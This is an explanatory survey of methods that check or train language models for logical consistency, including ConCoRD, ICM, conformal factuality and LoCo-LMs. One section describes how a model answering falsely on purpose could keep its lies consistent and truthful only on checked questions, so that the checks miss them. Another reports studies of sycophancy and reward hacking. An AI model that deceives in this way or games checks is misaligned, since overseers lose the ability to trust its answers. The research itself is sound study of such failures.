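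The theorems matter less for contradictions than for other kinds of coherence. They compare how well statements fit together when all of them could be true, but contradictory statements can't all be true, however reliable their source is. ConCoRD also uses the base model's confidence to decide which answer to reject. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a similar procedure in 1973, which finds the largest consistent sets of claims and then chooses the most plausible. The theorems apply more directly to entailment correction, which counts a statement's true consequences in its favour.

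### Consistency checks for forecasts

Coherence checks suit forecasting because they can be run before anyone knows whether a forecast was right. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether consistency can predict accuracy. They asked language models for probabilities on groups of related questions and measured how far each group of answers broke the rules of probability.

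Their main measure is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning, a trader can sell a $1 bet on each for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. The measure uses a market that charges more for moving probabilities near 0 or 1. For a forecast f that something will happen and g that it won't, the guaranteed profit is

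−2 × ln(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g))

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 get a score of 0.01, while forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 get 0.057. Both pairs add up to a total that is 0.1 away from 1, but the second error matters more because a forecast of 1% is a much stronger claim than a forecast of 10%.

Paleka and colleagues compared these scores with each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between its probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. They used 242 questions from prediction platforms and 1,000 generated from news articles, all resolved by August 2024. The forecasters were eight language models, with and without written reasoning. A correlation of 1 would mean that forecasters with more violations always had proportionally worse Brier scores:

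| Rule | Prediction platforms | News |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event is no more likely than its consequences | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency predicted accuracy overall, but how well it did so depended heavily on the rule. The first three rules are closest to the contradictions, equivalences and entailments that ConCoRD uses, and consistency with them predicted little about accuracy on the news questions. For negation, the less consistent forecasters even tended to be more accurate. Consistency with the conditional rule predicted accuracy much better on both sets of questions, perhaps because satisfying that rule requires a sense of how events depend on each other.

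Part of the correlation probably exists because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. With so few forecasters, the small advantage of the combined consistency score over MMLU could be due to chance.

Enforcing consistency with ArbitrageForecaster, a system by Paleka and colleagues, didn't reliably improve the base model's forecasts. The system generates related questions, asks the base model for forecasts and replaces them with the consistent forecasts that a trader would use to exploit their inconsistency. For example, if the base model gives 80% to an event and 50% to its negation, the adjusted forecasts are 67% and 33%. The 67% is a compromise between 80% and the 50% implied by the second answer, so it reduces error only if the second answer contains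 useful information that the first lacks.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the base model, the system became more consistent on the rules it enforced, and repeating the process helped further. It didn't reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate. These were preliminary runs with a few rules, because each repetition requires many more model calls. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster could satisfy several rules, including the one for negation, by answering 50% to everything. A model trained to maximise consistency might learn to do something similar.

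### Using coherence in place of labels

Some researchers use coherence to produce training labels when they have no answer key. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It starts with unlabelled claims and a pretrained model that has had no further training. ICM looks for the set of true and false labels with the highest score:

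score = α × mutual predictability − number of logical conflicts

ICM measures mutual predictability by prompting the model with all the claims but one, along with their labels, and taking the log probability the model gives to the label of the claim left out. It repeats this for every claim and adds up the log probabilities. The total is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model recognises. Simple rules define the logical conflicts; for example, two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be correct. The weight α sets the balance between mutual predictability and logical conflicts.

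The logical consistency term rules out contradictory labellings, and the mutual predictability term helps choose among the rest. One of the paper's examples has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. If exactly one claim in each pair is true, four of the sixteen possible labellings remain. One is correct, one is completely reversed, and two are half right. Logic can't distinguish between these four, but mutual predictability favours the correct one because the model has learned from text what people usually mean by "harmless".

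Checking every labelling would take too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. It picks another claim and gives it the label the model considers most likely in light of the existing ones.
3. If this creates a conflict, it tries the consistent ways of labelling the two claims involved and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, it accepts the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T gets smaller as the search goes on.

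Accepting some bad changes early keeps the search from getting stuck. A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted when T is 10 but only 14% when T is 1. The search can also return to earlier claims and relabel them.

Wen and colleagues then trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 on the labels. They compared ICM with training on existing labels, and with Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), an older method that looks in a model's internal activity for a pattern that gives opposite values to a statement and its negation. The table shows accuracy in percent:

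| Task | CCS | ICM | Existing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K (checking maths solutions) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Alpaca (choosing the more helpful and harmless reply) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

ICM came within about a percentage point of the existing labels on TruthfulQA and GSM8K, where those labels are the benchmark's correct answers. It did slightly better than the existing labels on Alpaca, where each label is one person's judgement. The models may have seen some of these public benchmarks in training. Wen and colleagues couldn't check this for Llama, but they also got good results with a Claude model on private data.

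This is the strongest evidence that coherence can lead to truth without labels, but logical consistency mattered less than mutual predictability. When Wen and colleagues removed the logical term, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. On Alpaca, the search without it almost always gave every claim the same label, and such labels are highly predictable but useless. They conclude that the logical term mainly prevents such failures, and that mutual predictability accounts for most of ICM's success. CCS depends much more on logical consistency and did far worse, although it also differs from ICM in other ways.

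ConCoRD has no equivalent of mutual predictability, so ICM's results provide little evidence about whether ConCoRD's relations make answers more truthful. But they do suggest that a pretrained model contains information about truth that its direct answers don't fully reflect.

ICM can find only patterns that the pretrained model already associates with the task. Wen and colleagues tested this with pairs of poems, where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the pretrained model didn't associate mentions of the sun with better poems.

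*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) supports a similar reading in theory. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's answers and argues that preferring coherent answers works as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting a small set of labels too closely. On this account, the benefit depends on how well the pretrained model approximates the source of the correct labels. Answers coherent in this sense could still repeat a mistake common in the training text.

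### Simpler methods and harder tests

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested simpler methods on the same datasets to find out which parts of ICM matter. In one method, bootstrapping, a model labels some examples, includes them in its next prompt, and repeats the process. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that bootstrapping produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute. Bootstrapping as they describe it has no logical rules, which is further evidence that logic isn't the main source of the gains.

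Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks make such methods look better than they are, because truth is often the most obvious pattern in the data. They paired each maths question with one correct and one incorrect solution, then added to the prompt a character who agreed with one of them at random. For most methods, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2.

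Logic can't prevent this error, because the wrong labels are as coherent as the right ones. Labelling the character's preferred solution as true and the other as false obeys the rule that two different answers can't both be correct, even though the labels track the character's opinion instead of the truth.

Another test used the methods to label political statements as factually correct or incorrect. Almost all produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods' confidence was about as high on the opinions as on the maths.

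A few labels from another task sometimes helped. Canavan and colleagues tried to separate safe computer commands from malicious ones when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. They measured how often a method would rank a random safe example above a random malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. No method without labels scored above 0.75. A classifier trained only on labelled number comparisons, such as whether one number is larger than another, scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

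These tests show that good results on a benchmark where truth stands out may not carry over to data where something else does. They didn't include ICM itself or any method that retrains the model, so they don't show how far ICM's accuracy would fall.

### Anchoring coherence to human labels

A system can guard against coherent falsehoods by checking some answers against the world. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) do this for step-by-step reasoning in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*. They count an answer as coherently factual if each claim follows from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. A correct step that relies on a missing or false step doesn't pass.

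Their method shortens an answer until it is likely to meet this standard:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims and maps which claims depend on which others.
2. The system generates five more answers to the same question. A claim that appears in few of them gets a high risk score.
3. It removes claims whose risk is above a threshold, along with any that depend on a removed claim.

The system sets the threshold using answers that people have already checked. For each one, it finds how high the threshold can go before the shortened answer contains an error. If there are 99 checked answers and the user wants 90% of new answers to be free of errors, the system chooses the highest threshold that stays within this limit for at least 90 of the 99. In general, for n checked answers and an allowed error rate α, the probability that a new answer is coherently factual is at least 1 − α.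 If the dependency maps are good enough and every original answer contains an error, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is 91% in this example.

This guarantee doesn't assume that the model's risk scores are calibrated. If the scores are poor, the system has to remove more claims, and in the worst case it returns nothing. On competition maths problems, Rubin-Toles and colleagues reached 90% factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims. But an error-free answer can still be incomplete, and only 64% of the error-free answers at that setting contained the correct final result.

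Keeping claims together with the steps that support them also made the shortened answers more useful. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues asked a GPT model to complete answers filtered at an allowed error rate of 5%, the model's error rate fell from 28% to 10%. It fell only to 26% when the filter evaluated each claim separately, ignoring its supporting steps.

The human labels provide the link to truth here. If a model made the same false claim in all its answers, the claim would get a low risk score, but the people checking the calibration answers would mark it as false, and the threshold would have to fall. The guarantee is still only as reliable as their judgement, and it holds only on average, over new questions of the same kind as the ones they checked. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also found that the dependency maps made no sense for biographies, where most facts don't depend on each other.

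ConCoRD has weaker ways to keep its answers true. It uses labelled questions to set β and λ, which can reduce the influence of a base model whose confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Context statements can also add outside facts. But neither guarantees how many of the final answers are true.

### Answers that are consistently false

Any set of answers that accurately describes a possible but unreal situation will pass a coherence check. Philosophers make the same point against theories that justify beliefs by coherence alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for every coherent set of beliefs there could be another that is equally coherent and incompatible with it.

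Suppose a model swaps the capitals of Georgia and Armenia. It answers that Yerevan is the capital of Georgia, that Georgia's parliament meets in Yerevan and that Tbilisi is the capital of Armenia. A relation model would find that these answers support each other, and nothing in those relations would lead the solver to change them. The answers would score high for consistency even though all three are false, because the score measures only whether they agree with each other.

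Accidental mistakes are easier to catch than deliberate falsehoods because they are rarely consistent with the model's other answers. A model that gets one capital wrong by accident will probably answer some related question correctly, and the two answers will conflict. A model that answers falsely on purpose could avoid such conflicts by working out what else would be true if its false answer were true, and answering accordingly. Asking more related questions makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

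The relation model's general knowledge limits which errors it can detect. It might reject the claim that a sparrow has gills, because it has learned that birds don't have them. It is much less likely to detect that the capitals of two similar countries have been swapped, since either city could plausibly be the capital of either country.

If the system adds an outside fact as a context statement, such as "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia", the swapped answers conflict with it. People checking a sample of the answers would also notice the error. But if a model answers truthfully on the kinds of questions people check and falsely on others, the checked sample doesn't represent the rest, and the guarantee from Rubin-Toles and colleagues doesn't apply. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can stay hidden, because people use these methods mainly where they have no correct labels to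 compare with.

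## When is a separate checker worth its cost with current models?

A coherence check is only worthwhile if models still contradict themselves. In April 2026 they did, at least on awkwardly worded logic questions. Gu and Chen rewrote each of 350 questions in four ways. One original question states that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. The answer is Yes. It stays Yes when the question becomes a double negation ("Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?") or when the first fact is replaced with its contrapositive ("If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining"). Another rewrite, "Is the ground not wet?", changes the answer to No.

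The table shows how often each model got the original right, all five versions right, and the original together with one kind of rewrite right (in percent):

| Model | Original | All five versions | Original and contrapositive | Original and double negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 |
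| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 |

The second column, which Gu and Chen call consistency, measures accuracy on whole groups of questions, so a group with five matching wrong answers would count as a failure. Most of the failures are still real inconsistencies. GPT-5.4-mini answered 346 original questions correctly but got every version right in only 211 groups, so in at least 135 groups it answered the original correctly and another version wrongly.

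Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason at length before answering raised its consistency from 60.3% to 85.4%. GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6% because two large changes cancelled out. With reasoning, its consistency on nested negations rose from 50% to 94%, but on questions about "all" and "some" it fell from 92% to 20%. It answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of those 250 questions and was wrong every time. Excluding that category, its consistency rose from 85.7% to 97.7%. Adding "think step by step" to the prompt instead had almost no effect on either model.

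ConCoRD might not help much with these errors, because its relation model would have to recognise that a doubly negated statement means the same as the original, and NLI models also make mistakes with negation. It would be simpler to reword questions in positive form before asking them, since the language models answered at least 93% of the originals correctly.

Larger models aren't always more consistent. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested pretrained models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters using their next-word probabilities. For example, a model that treats "dog" as a good continuation of "A Golden Retriever is a" should treat "mammal" as one too. The share of examples in which a model followed such rules better than chance fell from 79.7% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 45.2% for the largest. It fell from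 68.7% to 50.0% for Llama 3 and from 82.8% to 64.1% for Qwen3.

This partly reflects how the score works. If the model gives "dog" a probability of p and "mammal" a probability of q, the probability of following the rule is 1 − p(1 − q), and a model passes if it scores above chance, which is 0.75. A model with p = 0.3 and q = 0.4 scores 0.82 and passes. A model with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6 scores 0.64 and fails, although it is more confident in both true statements. The largest Gemma model tended to favour the specific word over the broader one, while the smallest did the opposite. People probably write "a golden retriever is a dog" more often than "a golden retriever is a mammal", so the larger model may just be better at predicting ordinary text. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse, and their tests of mutually exclusive categories showed no general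 decline with size.

Both studies used models available by April 2026, so newer models may do better. They also used generated test questions, which makes it hard to estimate how often a model contradicts itself in ordinary use. Someone considering a checker would need to measure that rate on their own questions first.

### How many comparisons a checker needs

If a base model gives J candidate answers to each of N questions, comparing every pair of candidates for different questions in both orders takes

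N(N − 1)J²

judgements. For 50 questions with two candidates each, that is 50 × 49 × 4 = 9,800, or 196 per question. Doubling the number of questions to 100 roughly quadruples the total, to 39,600. The solver itself adds only milliseconds per question.

Checking 50 answers could take 9,800 comparisons. A small NLI model can process many short pairs at once, so this may be affordable. Using a large language model as the relation model would be much more expensive, because each comparison could take a separate call.

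Comparing answers only within groups of related questions reduces the number of judgements. If the 50 questions are split into ten groups of five, the system needs 10 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 800 judgements. With groups of a fixed size, the total grows in proportion to the number of questions. Mitchell and colleagues solved the yes/no questions about each animal or plant separately. Comparing all 12,636 statements with each other would have taken about 160 million judgements, whereas comparing them within 85 groups of about 149 takes roughly 1.9 million.

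Another option is to search for likely conflicts. Software can convert each statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, find the statements with the most similar lists, and send only those to the relation model. With 100 candidate statements and the five closest matches for each, the relation model makes at most 1,000 judgements when it reads every pair in both orders. The student project MemoryBank similarly compared each new answer with only a few related earlier ones.

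Both shortcuts can miss conflicts. Grouping questions by country would separate "Tbilisi is the capital of Afghanistan" from "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia", so the system would never find that contradiction. A similarity search probably would, because the statements are almost identical. *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency* (Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman, 2023) gives the example of "It is the middle of summer" and "There is snow on the ground", which conflict but share few words. A similarity search might miss that conflict, but grouping questions by picture would keep the two statements together. Using both methods would therefore be safer than relying on one.

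### Majority voting and self-review

The main alternatives differ in how much extra work they need and in whether they compare answers to different questions. For the same 50 questions:

| Method | Extra work | Compares different questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Relation model, every pair | 9,800 short comparisons | Yes, two answers at a time |
| Relation model, ten groups of five | 800 short comparisons | Only within each group |
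| Majority vote over 20 samples | 950 more answers from the base model | No |
| Review of all answers in one prompt | One long answer from the base model | Yes, all at once |
| Training for consistency | None after training | Only during training |

Taking a majority vote over repeated samples makes a model more likely to return its most common answer to each question. If a model answers a yes/no question correctly 60% of the time and its samples are independent, a vote over 21 samples is correct about 83% of the time. If it is correct only 40% of the time, the vote is correct about 17% of the time. Voting therefore removes occasional mistakes but reinforces those the model makes more than half the time.

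Voting is a reasonable choice when random errors are the main problem. Tests by Salla and colleagues showed that it is a poor way to remove conflicts between questions. The share of votes for each answer can still serve as a confidence estimate.

Asking the model to review all its answers together addresses those conflicts. The prompt contains each answer once, so its length grows in proportion to the number of questions. The model can detect conflicts among three or more answers, which pairwise comparison misses. But it may repeat the misconception that caused an error, or make too many changes. In the tests by He and colleagues, models that reviewed a whole set of claims in one prompt sometimes deleted too many. Those claims came from other sources and the models could only delete them, so the result is indirect evidence about how well models correct their own answers.

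For a short list of questions, a single review is easy enough to try before building a separate checker. A user can compare the two on a sample with known answers, counting how many wrong answers each one corrects and how many right answers it changes to wrong ones.

### Training a model to follow logical rules

When a model is trained to be logically consistent, most of the extra computation happens before the model is used. Calanzone and colleagues call their models LoCo-LMs, for logically consistent language models. Their retrained version of Macaw-Large scored higher than ConCoRD on the yes/no task. Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, and their loss is high when the model's probabilities conflict with a rule.

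Take the rule that flowers are mortal. Suppose the model gives a probability of p to "a daffodil is a flower" and q to "a daffodil is mortal". Treating the two as independent, the answers break the rule with probability p(1 − q), and the loss is

−ln(1 − p(1 − q))

This loss alone would allow the model to become consistent by denying that a daffodil is a flower. Calanzone and colleagues prevent this by adding known facts. If the training data state that a daffodil is a flower, only answers that accept both statements count as satisfying the rule, and the loss becomes −ln(pq). With invented probabilities, the two versions give:

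| p (flower) | q (mortal) | Loss from the rule alone | Loss with the known fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 3.22 |

With the rule alone, the loss is lowest in the last row, where the model has rejected a true statement. Adding the known fact makes that row's loss by far the highest.

The rules helped most when labelled facts were scarce. With 5% of the facts, ordinary training gave an F1 of 0.72 and a consistency score of 0.82, while training with rules gave 0.81 and 0.92. Macaw-Large had scored 0.81 and 0.83 before training, so training with rules on 5% of the facts made it more consistent but no more accurate. With 75% of the facts, the two methods performed nearly equally.

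A LoCo-LM needs no solver or relation model when it answers questions. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025), a later version of the work, describes the approach as a middle ground between large-scale retraining and leaving the reasoning to external tools. It still requires a set of reliable rules and access to the model's parameters.

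### Using a relation model during training

Tascon-Morales and colleagues showed that a relation model can supply the rules. They worked on questions about pictures, where datasets rarely record which answers imply others. They trained an NLI model on a general dataset and then on 2,000 hand-labelled pairs of questions and answers. The model labelled about 79% of validation pairs correctly, and they used it to label the rest of the training data.

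They then trained picture models with an extra loss for each implication. If one answer implies another, and the model gives them probabilities of p and q, the extra loss is

−(1 − q) × ln(1 − p) − p × ln(q)

With p = 0.9, this is 3.29 when q is 0.2 and 0.33 when q is 0.9. Training keeps the ordinary loss for wrong answers, which discourages the model from becoming consistent by getting both wrong.

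Tascon-Morales and colleagues compared this training with leaving the model alone and flipping one answer in each conflicting pair afterwards. The results for LXMERT, in percent, were:

| Method | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| No consistency method | 75.10 | 76.24 |
| Training with predicted relations | 75.17 | 78.75 |
| Flip a random answer in each conflict | 69.67 | 75.99 |
| Flip the first answer | 73.81 | 71.94 |
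| Flip the second answer | 65.82 | 87.56 |

Flipping the second answer raised consistency by 11 points but lowered accuracy by 9. This isn't a fair test of ConCoRD, because none of the flipping rules used the model's confidence. ConCoRD does use it, and raised LXMERT's accuracy by 5 points on a different set of picture questions.

Training raised LXMERT's consistency by 2.5 points, but the change in accuracy was too small to distinguish from random variation. The gains were larger on medical questions about eye scans, where the dataset already included the correct relations. Accuracy rose from 81.2% to 83.6% and consistency from 90.0% to 95.8%. Better relations may explain part of the difference, although the model and the questions also differed. Giving the consistency loss too much weight made the answers more consistent but less accurate.

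### The case for training consistency more broadly

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argue that developers should train for consistency in general. Ordinary training scores each answer separately. They propose adding a function φ (phi) that scores the answers to several related questions together, for example 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. Training would then maximise

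ordinary training score + weight × average value of φ

With these values, the average of φ is the negative of the share of inconsistent sets. With a different φ, the same method could target contradictions between factual claims, different answers to reworded questions, or sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts. Developers could also make consistency a strict requirement, or move the model's probabilities to the closest ones that satisfy that requirement.

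Defining φ correctly isn't trivial. For factual consistency, Pres and colleagues propose that a model should answer True to one of two contradictory statements and False to the other. This works in their example, where the model has just learned that one statement is true. Applied to every contradictory pair, the rule would penalise a model for correctly answering False to both "a poodle is a cat" and "a poodle is a bird". ConCoRD avoids this by ruling out only the case where both answers are True.

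Pres and colleagues anticipate the objection that their approach only moves the difficulty to choosing φ. They reply that judging whether two answers are consistent is easier than producing consistent answers, and that language models can do the judging. That is plausible for simple contradictions, but the judge's errors then affect training, just as the relation model's errors affect ConCoRD.

They also accept that a model could avoid contradictions by giving vague or overly cautious answers. To prevent this, they suggest continuing to reward helpful and specific answers, or limiting how far training can move the model from its original behaviour. They leave open how much consistency training would hurt tasks that need flexible answers. They answer the objection that larger models and more data have often beaten hand-designed structure by saying that their method constrains only a model's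 behaviour, not its architecture. The paper makes a case for research and doesn't test the general method.

Pres and colleagues also note a result that should make developers cautious. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained open models to misbehave and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In the sycophancy test, a user might suggest that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6) and ask whether that is right. Consistency training made the models less sycophantic in only 25% of 174 runs, but it reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 63% of 175 runs.

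The proposed explanation is that sycophantic answers follow much the same pattern across prompts, so rewarding agreement between outputs can strengthen that pattern. Reward hacking took many forms, which made it less stable. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in Llama models without instruction training but hardly changed in the instruction-trained versions.

Changing a model's parameters can alter behaviour unrelated to the training target. After consistency training, the average score on a test of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. Other kinds of further training might have done the same. None of the seven consistency training methods enforced entailment or contradiction between different questions, so training on logical rules might not have this effect. Africa and Mani recommend repeating safety tests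 after consistency training, which adds to its cost.

### When a separate checker makes sense

The strongest reason to use a separate checker is that the base model can't be retrained. Many users can only use a model through a company's online service, and others share one model between applications and can't change it for a single task. A checker needs only the model's answers, and switching it off restores the original behaviour. If developers can retrain the model and already have reliable rules for the subject, retraining may be better, especially if they expect to ask many questions.

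A checker also needs related questions, because answers to unrelated questions almost never conflict. Fifty questions about one company's products, staff and offices, for example, offer many chances to find a conflict. For a single question, the system would have to generate related statements or retrieve outside evidence, which adds to the cost.

Confidence scores matter because a contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. The LXMERT flipping results show what can happen without them. The user also needs some labelled questions to check whether the scores are reliable and to set β and λ.

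Finally, a separate checker can record why an answer changed. In the Kabul example, the record could show that the system replaced Tbilisi because the checker gave a 0.9 probability that this answer contradicted a more confident one about Georgia. A person can then decide whether the two answers really conflict. A retrained model leaves no such record. A language model that reviews its own answers can explain a change, but its explanation may not give the real cause.

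### When the model's probabilities aren't available

ConCoRD needs a probability for each candidate answer, and some providers don't supply one. Even when they do, the probability may be of little use if the model reasons before answering. The reasoning has usually determined the final answer by the time the model writes it, so the probability of that answer may be close to 1 however doubtful the reasoning was.

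One substitute is to ask each question several times and use each answer's share of the samples as its estimate. If 18 of 20 samples answer Tbilisi and two answer Kabul, the estimates are 0.9 and 0.1. Rubin-Toles and colleagues used a similar count to estimate which claims were risky. At 20 samples per question, 50 questions require 1,000 answers instead of 50.

The estimate is also coarse. If all 20 samples agree, the share is 1 and the odds are infinite, so no contradiction can change the answer. With two candidates, adding one to each count lowers the share to 21/22, or about 0.95, and the odds to 21. But every unanimous answer then has the same odds, so when two conflict, the solver has no basis for choosing between them.

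A substitute that takes less compute is to ask the model how confident it is. Pres and colleagues cite evidence that models are often overconfident when they state a probability, and that reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good answers, can make this worse. Labelled questions can help correct these probabilities: if the answers that a model rates at 95% are right only 70% of the time, the system can use 0.7 instead. But this correction can't separate two answers that the model rates equally.

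A third option is to have an open model assign probabilities to the closed model's candidates. These probabilities are easy to obtain, but they measure the open model's confidence, which may not predict the closed model's mistakes well.

If none of these estimates is reliable, the system can treat the candidates as equally likely and rely on outside evidence, as FactReasoner does. In the capitals example, a reliable passage stating that Kabul is the capital of Afghanistan would settle the conflict without any confidence score from the base model.
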